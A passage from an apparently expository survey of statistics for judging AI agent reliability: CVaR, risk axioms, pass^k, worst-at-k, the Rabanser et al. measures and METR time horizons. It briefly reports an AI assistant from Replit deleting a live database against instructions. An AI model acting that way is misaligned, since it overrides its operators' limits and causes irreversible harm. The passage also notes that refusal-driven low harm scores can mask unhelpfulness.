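CVaR at 5%, the mean return of the worst 5% of attempts, equals the lowest mean return of any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of attempts. If a subgroup is exactly 5% of attempts, swapping one of its attempts for a worse one from outside lowers its mean. Once no such swap is possible, the subgroup is the worst 5% of all attempts. A larger subgroup has to include better attempts as well, so its mean can't be lower.

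This lets the evaluator directly measure a subgroup's performance, as Li et al. did with the warfarin data, whereas the mean only bounds it. At a tolerance of 0.02, the lower bound for a subgroup of 5% is 0.6. B is exactly at this bound, while A and C are far above it.

CVaR also shows how much the average could fall if the mix of instances changed after the test. Majumdar and Pavone describe a theorem showing that CVaR and a family of similar measures each equal the worst expected result over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every mix in which no outcome is more than 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely as it was in the test. If B's lost parcels were all addressed to islands, and island parcels rose 20-fold, from 2% to 40% of the total, B's average would fall to 0.60.

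These subgroups consist of attempts, and an evaluator who wants to protect groups of customers has to be careful here. An agent that loses 2% of parcels at random has the same CVaR as B, 0.60, but no village does worse than any other in the long run. To separate the two agents, the evaluator can attempt each instance many times, average the results for each instance, and then calculate CVaR from those averages. It is still 0.60 for B but 0.98 for the agent that fails at random. (Repeated attempts also make other measures possible, such as pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at an instance, and worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among them.)

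The worst subgroup can also differ between policies. *World Requirement Model* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the consequences of changed requirements, notes this about its own results. The system's seven lowest scores out of 28 averaged 0.546, compared with 0.413 for a simpler method, but the two sets of seven may contain different cases. If one delivery agent loses parcels sent to the islands and another loses the same number sent to the mountains, their CVaRs are equal, even though the second agent serves the islanders better.

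### Choosing the tail

If CVaR at share q has a pass mark of 1 − η, total failures can make up at most η × q of attempts, provided that η is less than 1. With a pass mark of 0.9 at 5%, the limit is 0.1 × 0.05, or one attempt in 200. A and C both pass. Getting the same limit from the mean alone would require a pass mark of 0.995, which both would fail.

If the limit is one total failure in 10,000 attempts, CVaR at 5% would need a pass mark of 0.998, and A and C would again fall below it. The evaluator can keep the pass mark at 0.9 by using CVaR at 0.1%, but measuring the worst thousandth of attempts takes far more data, or a special method such as the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

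The share also determines how severely CVaR treats B:

| Share of worst attempts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At every share, A's CVaR is at least as high as C's, and C's is at least as high as B's. Statisticians call this relationship second-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who dislikes spread in the returns, however slightly, should therefore prefer A to C and C to B. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes this test for comparing language models, because a simpler form of dominance does not capture the risk of very low scores.

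Dominance doesn't require anyone to choose a share, but it often can't rank two agents. For example, an agent that fails totally in one attempt in 1,000 and is otherwise perfect has a mean of 0.999, which is higher than C's, but its CVaR at 0.1% is 0, which is lower than C's, so neither agent dominates. Dominance also can't show which policies are good enough, because it only ranks them.

### Axioms for measures of risk

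Another way to choose a statistic is to list the conditions a reasonable one should meet. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues did this for financial assets in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Majumdar and Pavone adapted their four conditions to robots and added two more. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires every owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs their robot might cause, and they define the robot's risk as the size of that deposit.

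| Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every situation needs at least as large a deposit. |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of €100 adds €100 to the deposit. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits. |
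| Comonotone additivity | If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum. |
| Law invariance | Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need equal deposits. |

A measure that meets the first four conditions is *coherent*. CVaR, the mean and the worst case meet all six. Value at risk fails only subadditivity. The sum of mean and variance meets only law invariance.

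Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive, so two systems together can have a higher VaR than the sum of their separate VaRs. This can affect an acceptance test. Suppose that each of two delivery vans loses its load on 4% of days, independently of the other. VaR at 5%, which ignores the worst 5% of days, is zero for each van. But at least one van loses its load on 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% of days, so the VaR for both together is one load. An evaluator could accept each van but reject the fleet. CVaR at 5%, the average loss over the worst 5% of days, is 0.8 loads for each van and about 1.03 loads for both together, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

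Monotonicity seems hard to give up, because a rule without it can accept one policy and reject another that is better on every instance. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity are useful because the evaluator chose which results count as 0 and 1, and a linear change of scale shouldn't change the order of the policies. The case for subadditivity is weaker. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question it for low-level control, where a humanoid robot might receive one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't stay upright and watch its target separately, so it is unclear what a separate risk value for each penalty would mean.

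The conditions also don't determine which statistic to use. The mean and the worst case both satisfy all of them, although the mean doesn't reflect spread and the worst case depends only on the worst outcome. Regulators have to choose a specific measure. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

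CVaR has a defect that these conditions don't rule out. A policy can meet a CVaR pass mark in each of two parts of a task but miss it on the whole task, which can't happen with the mean. Suppose that town and country deliveries are equally common, that a town delivery returns 0.5, 0.9 or 0.9 with equal chance, and that a country delivery returns 0.4, 1 or 1 with equal chance. The mean of the worst two thirds is 0.7 in both places. For all deliveries together, the worst two thirds are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and their mean is 0.675. The agent therefore meets a pass mark of 0.7 in town and in the country but misses it overall.

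Majumdar and Pavone describe the same problem for plans with several steps. A robot using CVaR may reject a plan at the start even though it would accept that plan one step later in every situation that could arise. Applying CVaR separately at each step removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is hard to interpret.

### Exponential risk

Exponential risk, also called entropic risk, includes every return but gives bad ones more weight. On the scale of returns it is

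−(1/θ) × ln E[e^(−θR)]

where θ (theta) is a positive number that represents caution. The result approaches the mean when θ is close to 0 and the minimum when θ is very large.

| θ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.391 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.967 |

Ranking policies by this number is the same as ranking them by the expected value of the utility function −e^(−θR), so the ranking satisfies the independence condition of expected utility theory, which CVaR violates. But the number lacks positive homogeneity, meaning that multiplying every loss by ten does not generally multiply the risk by ten. At θ = 1, B's risk in terms of loss is about 0.034. If we measure losses in units a tenth as large, so that a lost parcel counts as 10, the risk becomes 6.1 instead of 0.34. A value of θ therefore can't be interpreted without the units of loss, and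 few evaluators would know whether to choose 1 or 10.

### Two-part rules

An evaluator doesn't have to put everything into one number. A two-part rule accepts a policy if

E[R] ≥ 1 − ε and P(R < f) ≤ δ′

where δ′ (delta prime) is the highest acceptable failure probability. The table uses ε = 0.02, f = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.001.

| Agent | Mean | Probability of a return below 0.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
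| A | 0.98 | 0 | pass |
| B | 0.98 | 0.02 | fail |
| C | 0.98 | 0 | pass |
| Returns 0.9 every time | 0.9 | 0 | fail |
| Fails totally once in 2,000 attempts, otherwise perfect | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | pass |
| Returns 0.5 in 4% of attempts, otherwise perfect | 0.98 | 0 | pass |

The first part rejects agents that are mediocre throughout, and the second rejects those that fail badly too often. Lowering δ′ to 0.0001 would still let A and C pass, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the mean would reject them.

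The agent in the last row passes because its bad results are exactly at the floor. If half-failed deliveries matter, the evaluator can raise the floor or add another limit with a higher floor. Enough of these limits would form a scale like aviation's, with a separate probability limit for each level of severity. The evaluator could also replace the second part with a limit on CVaR, which would take into account how bad each failure is.

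The second limit can reject the agent with the higher mean return. An agent that fails completely in 0.11% of attempts and is otherwise perfect has a mean of 0.9989 but breaks this limit, while agent A passes with a mean of 0.98. If the returns were utilities, the rejected agent would be the better one by expected utility. The second limit therefore makes sense only if the score understates how bad the failures are, as ordinary test scores usually do.

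The second part can also use a different score. If a test gives 0 to every failure, a floor on the return can't separate harmless failures from catastrophic ones, but a limit on the probability of *harm* can. Catastrophic failures are a realistic concern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a recent incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

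Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a safety constraint and, separately, how severe its violations are, weighting them 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead.

However, their combined safety score is itself an average:

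1 − (probability of a violation) × (mean severity of violations)

An agent with catastrophic violations (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. An agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks gets the same score, because 0.01 × 1 and 0.04 × 0.25 both equal 0.01. Distinguishing these agents requires constraining frequency and severity separately.

### When safety improves because the agent does less

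Constrained reinforcement learning builds a similar rule into training by having the agent maximise its expected return while keeping its expected cost, such as damage from collisions, within a budget. Since the budget applies to an average, it permits rare disasters. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) sets a budget of 25 per driving episode and counts a cost above 100 as a catastrophe. By Markov's inequality, a policy that meets this budget could still have a catastrophe in almost a quarter of its episodes.

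Tetteh and Fleming therefore report the catastrophe rate as well. They tested whether scores from an image-recognition model could make simulated driving safer. In the hardest of three settings, the share of episodes with a catastrophe fell from 31.6% with the standard method to 19.4% with theirs. (At a rate of 31.6%, the average cost must be more than 31.6, well over the budget.) In the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

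Some of the improvement in the hard setting may have come from driving less. With the new method, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a very low return, compared with 5.2% before. On a separate racing task, no policy completed one stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just travelled a shorter distance. A limit on failures alone would favor a car that hardly moves, so the rule also needs a minimum average return.

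### From trained agents to language models

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) were early advocates of reporting risk alongside performance. For a finished policy, they recommended calculating the interquartile range (the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles) and CVaR from repeated attempts. The interquartile range would be misleading on its own, because it is 0 for both A and B and 0.04 for C, which makes B look perfectly steady.

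They applied these measures to five training methods on seven simulated robot tasks. The two methods with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, produced policies that did relatively poorly on both measures of reliability. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median than IQN but was less reliable by many of their measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses the same approach.

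Chan and colleagues' formula for CVaR averages all returns at or below the 5% quantile. B's 5% quantile is 1, so the formula averages every attempt and gives 0.98 instead of 0.60. Majumdar and Pavone's version gives 0.60 because it averages exactly the worst 5%. The two versions agree when returns vary smoothly, but they can differ greatly on the many agent tests that award only 0 or 1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses training a model on the worst share of its responses instead of on all of them, uses the same definition as Chan and colleagues.

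*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses CVaR as its main measure of harm in the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, but the judges didn't know which model had written an answer. *SHARP* combines the judges' scores with a formula like the one for exponential risk, which gives a severe score more weight than an average would. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 1 give about 0.78 instead of 0.33.

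On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the worst 5% of answers averaged between 0.96 and 0.998 for ten of the models, which made these models hard to tell apart. Abhishek and his co-authors therefore used a logarithmic scale without an upper limit. They propose accepting a model if its CVaR on this scale is no higher than a chosen tolerance.

| Model | Mean harm | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
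| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide large differences in the worst answers, but their own table gives little support for this. Ranking all 11 models by the mean instead of CVaR only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A CVaR limit of 4 accepts the first five models in the table and rejects the other six, as does a limit of 0.6 on the mean. CVaR could still matter for other models or prompts. Abhishek and colleagues also caution that a low score may come from refusing to answer, which is the same problem as the car that hardly moves.

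Other researchers report several points in the tail instead of one. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tests models on 700 harmful prompts and reports seven quantiles, from 10% to 99%, and the share of responses above a harm threshold. Only about seven responses lie beyond the 99% quantile, so its value can change noticeably from one test to the next. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method for keeping a quantile or the CVaR of human-rated toxicity below a target.

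CVaR is also useful for choosing between programs that language models write. *CVaR-RMD* (2026) reports that selecting these programs by CVaR instead of by their mean reduced failures on three optimisation problems while average performance stayed competitive. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) compares each new program with an existing one on the same instances and takes the CVaR of the differences in cost. If the new program has a lower average cost even on the 5% of instances where it compares worst, its average cost over all instances must also be lower. The limit for an acceptable policy is then the performance of the program already in use.

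In those experiments, selecting by CVaR improved the worst 5% of differences more than selecting by a percentile did. This is partly expected, since CVaR measures the worst 5%. More surprisingly, selecting by CVaR also produced larger average improvements than selecting by the mean did, 14% larger on one problem and 66% larger on another.

For models that are almost always right, the failure probability may be the only number worth reporting. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on school mathematics problems built from templates, where all of them score well above 99%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.0254% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.0614%. Since each answer is either right or wrong, these figures contain the same information as the average. Both models would score 100% if rounded to whole percentages, but the more precise figures show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B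 fails more than twice as often.

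## Repeated-run measures in current agent evaluations

Two customers who ask an airline the same question should get the same answer. An agent built on a language model may give them different answers, because its output is partly random and an early difference can change the rest of a conversation. Evaluators therefore increasingly run such agents several times on each task and report how often every run succeeds.

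### Succeeding in every attempt

The best-known measure of this kind, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. A second language model plays a customer with a request such as returning a water bottle or changing a flight. The agent can look up and edit the company's records, and it must follow written rules, which sometimes require it to refuse a request. An attempt scores 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know, and 0 otherwise. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

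Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same instance, averaged over instances. If the agent succeeds on instance i with probability pᵢ, then

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all instances

The older measure pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program, but not customer service, where a correct second attempt doesn't help a customer whose flight the agent has already wrongly cancelled.

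To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each instance n times, counts the successes c, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 for that instance is 0.2. With ten successes, the estimate is 1. Individual estimates vary widely but are correct on average. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, they average 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

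In June 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. This figure would have been about 2% if the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same 61% of tasks. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

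Yao and colleagues set the agent's model to be as predictable as possible but let the simulated customer's wording vary, so their pass^k partly measures how well an agent handles different phrasings of the same request.

### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each instance, while another always succeeds on 90% of the instances and always fails on the rest.

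| Attempts (k) | pass^k, erratic agent | pass^k, second agent | pass@k, erratic agent | pass@k, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.90 |

These agents have the same mean success rate but clearly different pass^8 scores. For any agent with a mean success rate of m, pass^k lies between mᵏ and m. The erratic agent is at the bottom of this range and the second agent is at the top.

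Pass^k therefore penalises random failures more than failures that recur on the same instances. With a pass mark of 0.8 on pass^8, an evaluator would reject an agent that fails at random in 3% of attempts, since 0.97⁸ is about 0.78, but accept one that always fails on the same fifth of instances. Agent B from the parcel example always loses the same 2% of parcels, so its pass^k is 0.98 for every k. An agent that loses 2% at random has a pass^8 of 0.85, even though it permanently cuts off no customer.

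Which kind of failure is worse depends on what happens afterwards. If someone notices the failure and can undo it, an erratic agent can try again and may succeed, while an agent that always fails on the same instances will fail again. But a developer who knows which instances those are can repair the agent or pass those requests to a person. Neither remedy helps when the first failure is irreversible.

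To detect both kinds of failure, an evaluator can report pass^k together with the lowest per-instance averages. For example, the mean of the lowest 5% of those averages (their conditional value at risk at 5%) is 0.9 for the erratic agent and 0 for the second agent.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the mean success rate. The erratic agent scores 0.81 and the second agent scores 1. But an agent that succeeds every time on a tenth of the instances and never on the rest also scores 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the mean.

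Repeating an instance under identical conditions also leaves out much of what varies in real use, so an agent can have a high pass^k on the original instances and still fail when someone rewords the request. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) reorders the options in multiple-choice questions and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds deliberate disturbances and technical faults to repeated runs.

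### Recent gaps between sometimes and always

Newer models still show large gaps. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work in real software products that takes several steps and gives no partial credit. It reports how many instances each model solved at least once in three attempts and how many it solved every time. Subtraction gives the share that a model solved only sometimes:

| Model | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
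|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest mean success rate of the 11 models, at 73.8%. Its lead was almost five percentage points when one success in three attempts was enough, but only about one point when all three attempts had to succeed.

The choice of measure matters even more in APIFlow-Bench, which *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites and which allows five attempts per instance. Agents' scores spanned 7 percentage points when only the best attempt counted, but 44 when all five had to succeed. Counting only the best attempt would therefore have hidden large differences in the agents' dependability.

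### The worst of several answers

Pass^k requires each run to be scored as either a success or a failure. Medical answers often fall in between, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) used worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. When every score is 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

Suppose a chatbot's answer to a question scores 0.9 four times out of five and 0.2 otherwise. The mean is 0.76. The chance that eight answers are all good is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so worst-at-8 is

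0.2 + 0.17 × (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.32

A chatbot that scores 0.76 every time has the same mean, but its worst-at-8 is still 0.76.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped develop it and write its scoring criteria. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were still about a third lower than their averages.

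*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same measure to 60 cases with ten answers each. Between k = 1 and k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, while the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. Claude-3.7 had the lowest score at k = 10, below 0.1. With only ten answers per case, worst-at-10 is just the lowest score in the sample, so one grading mistake can completely change a case's result.

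*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), a more recent test of dental advice, reports that worst-at-k fell for every model as k rose from 1 to 10. Adding an answer can never raise the lowest score, so the size of the fall is more informative than its direction. Scores fell least on multiple-choice questions and most in conversations with several turns, where a model can fail to ask for an important fact or lose track of what the patient has said.

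Worst-at-k has the same limitation as pass^k. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to a question every time, its score on that question is the same at k = 10 as at k = 1.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues, who warn in the paper against letting averages hide catastrophic failures, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

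The researchers tested agents on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 instances that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench was reduced to 26 instances because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every instance five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each attempt, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

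From these runs they calculated twelve measures:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | accuracy kept after tool faults, after format changes and after rewording |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration); whether successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination); the Brier score, which combines the two |
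| Safety | share of attempts without a violation; how mild the violations are |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all instances

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An instance that the agent always or never solves contributes 1, and one that it solves half of the time would contribute 0. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), and p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of the results within an instance, the measure captures only this part of the spread and leaves out differences between instances. With many attempts per instance, the erratic agent with 90% success scores 0.64 and the agent that fails on fixed instances scores 1. So does an agent that fails every attempt at everything.

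Perfect consistency for a useless agent is deliberate, because Rabanser's team want to measure reliability independently of ability. The separation is incomplete, though. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores at least 0.81, however erratic it is, while one that succeeds half of the time can score 0. Five attempts also make erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent that succeeds with a probability of 50% on every instance should score 0, but on average it will score 0.2, because the successes in five attempts never split evenly. (An earlier preprint also had a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency, which readers spotted.)

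The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety, which has a separate score. That score can still hide catastrophic violations, as the two agents with a safety score of 0.99 showed.

The severity scale behind the safety score is also compressed. GPT-4o rates each problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert these ratings into the three severity weights. A destructive operation such as deleting data counts four times as much as a wrong output, whereas the owner in the earlier database example considered destruction 1,000 times as bad as a harmless failure. By the owner's standards, one agent may therefore be far more dangerous than another with the same safety score.

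### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where agents have to deal with the open internet.

Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Outcome consistency, however, stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, newer models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at predicting which of their attempts had failed. Users need those predictions if they want to check only the doubtful results.

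The comparison between accuracy and reliability has some weaknesses. Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool faults and format changes, so these two measures, which make up two ninths of the overall score, had little room to improve. The scales also differ, because a ten-point rise in accuracy means the agent solves ten more instances in a hundred, while a ten-point rise in an average of several different scores has no such simple meaning. The slow growth of the overall score is therefore weaker evidence than the low consistency on identical requests.

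The researchers list other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and a language model judged safety. They also minimized variation in the models' outputs where possible, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The τ-bench results rest on 26 instances, so each accounts for almost 4% of the total.

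Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability does not automatically make current agents reliable. They concede that an agent that never fails is consistent, but note that current agents are far from that point and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This argument is convincing for agents that fail in a tenth or a third of their attempts. When failures are rare, however, outcome consistency is close to its maximum of 1 and varies little between agents. An agent that fails at random in 1% of attempts scores 0.96, and one that fails in 0.1% scores 0.996, whether the failures are late replies or deleted databases.

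They also argue that the standard should depend on how independently the agent works. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### Time horizons as pass marks

METR, a research organisation, sets a required success rate and measures how difficult problems can be before an agent falls below it. It measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the human completion time of problems on which an agent succeeds half of the time.

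For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first finds out how long experts take on problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each problem and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on problems they solve, so the horizons describe how hard the problems are, not how long the agent works.

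In Hernández-Orallo's terms, all problems of the same length form a task. The 50% horizon is the greatest length at which the agent is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the greatest length at which it is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.2.

In January, METR (2026) published estimates from a suite of 228 problems. The 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left little evidence of its limit. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

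The 80% horizon is much shorter. METR published both figures for two models in late 2025, using the first version of its suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | about 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | about 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time horizon at 50% success but a slightly shorter one at 80%. Its chance of success fell more gradually as problems got longer, so it compared favorably on long problems but not on short ones. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the change in ranking could be due to chance, but the gap between the two horizons is large for both models. The headline figure of almost five hours would have been ten times too long for someone who needs 80% success.

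In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the 50% figures partly for this reason. He accepts that the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate but notes that they are far lower. He also doubts that either figure is a good guide to real work, because many of the problems are unrealistic. For example, few of them penalise mistakes, which matters to anyone worried about catastrophic failures.

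According to METR, these success rates reflect both problems that an agent fails every time and problems that it fails only on some runs. On problems that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these problems was therefore about one third, and its pass@6 was about two thirds.

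METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is meant to keep up with stronger models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer problems and more open-ended ones. In one of the new problems, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

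Results can also differ between benchmarks and everyday work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At the same tolerance, an agent may be acceptable on well-specified problems with automatic scoring but not on an employee's usual workload.

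### Why not measure a 99% horizon?

Even the 80% mark permits failure in one attempt out of five, while aviation tolerates a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon, and its own curve helps to explain why. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the problem in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls with length. The two horizons in the table are enough to calculate b for each model and extend the curve to 99%. The result is about 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 40 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

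These figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and a small change in either horizon would shift them considerably, so they are not credible measurements. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require many more problems, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The longer problems it has been adding help with the opposite difficulty of finding something the best agents can't do.

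METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is a reasonable guess about how fast they grow, but it doesn't give the length of the tasks an agent can currently solve 99 times out of 100.

Faulty problems become a serious obstacle when the pass mark is very high. Yao and colleagues examined one GPT-4o conversation for each of the 115 shop instances in τ-bench and found 40 failures, four of which came from errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Those four instances make little difference to a success rate of 65%, but they are 3.5% of the test. If a perfect agent had also failed them, it would have scored 96.5% and missed a 99% pass mark.

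## How many trials it takes to verify that a policy passes

An evaluator can only estimate a policy's expected return by running the policy in repeated trials and averaging the results. A lucky or unlucky sample can put that estimate on the wrong side of the pass mark, so the evaluator also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough.

In Hernández-Orallo's approach, the number of trials depends on the confidence level, 1 − δ (delta), which is the required probability that the verdict on a policy is right. With δ = 0.05, the test may be wrong one time in twenty. Requiring δ = 0 would make testing endless, because even after a million successes the next attempt may fail.

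He compares this demand to *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In Valiant's setting, a program sees random examples and produces a rule for classifying new ones. The rule is approximately correct if it errs on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source, and the program must find such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The first allowance covers cases too rare to appear among the examples, and the second covers an unrepresentative sample. Hernández-Orallo writes his version as

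Pr(r* − r̂ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r* is the best achievable expected return and r̂ is the average of the trials so far. Strictly, the condition should concern the policy's true expected return, since the tester already knows r̂.

### The trial count

The 2015 papers estimate the necessary number of trials, n, as

n ≥ z²σ² / (r̂ + ε − r*)²

The formula assumes that averages of n trials follow a normal distribution. The true mean then lies within zσ/√n of the observed average with probability 1 − δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return and z depends only on δ (1.96 for δ = 0.05 and 2.58 for δ = 0.01). The tester can stop once this margin is no larger than the gap between the observed average and the pass mark of r* − ε. Solving for n gives the formula.

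Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 73% more trials. Doubling the variance σ² doubles the number of trials, and halving the gap quadruples it.

At a tolerance of 0.02, agents A, B and C are all exactly on the pass mark, so the gap is zero and no number of trials can verify B or C. (For A, whose returns never vary, the formula gives zero divided by zero.) Raising the tolerance to 0.03 widens the gap to 0.01. Agent C then needs 16 trials and agent B needs 753, although their expected returns are equal. But the tester doesn't know the variance in advance, and B will probably look steady over its first 16 trials.

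### The VerifyNorm procedure

Hernández-Orallo's VerifyNorm procedure estimates the variance as it goes along:

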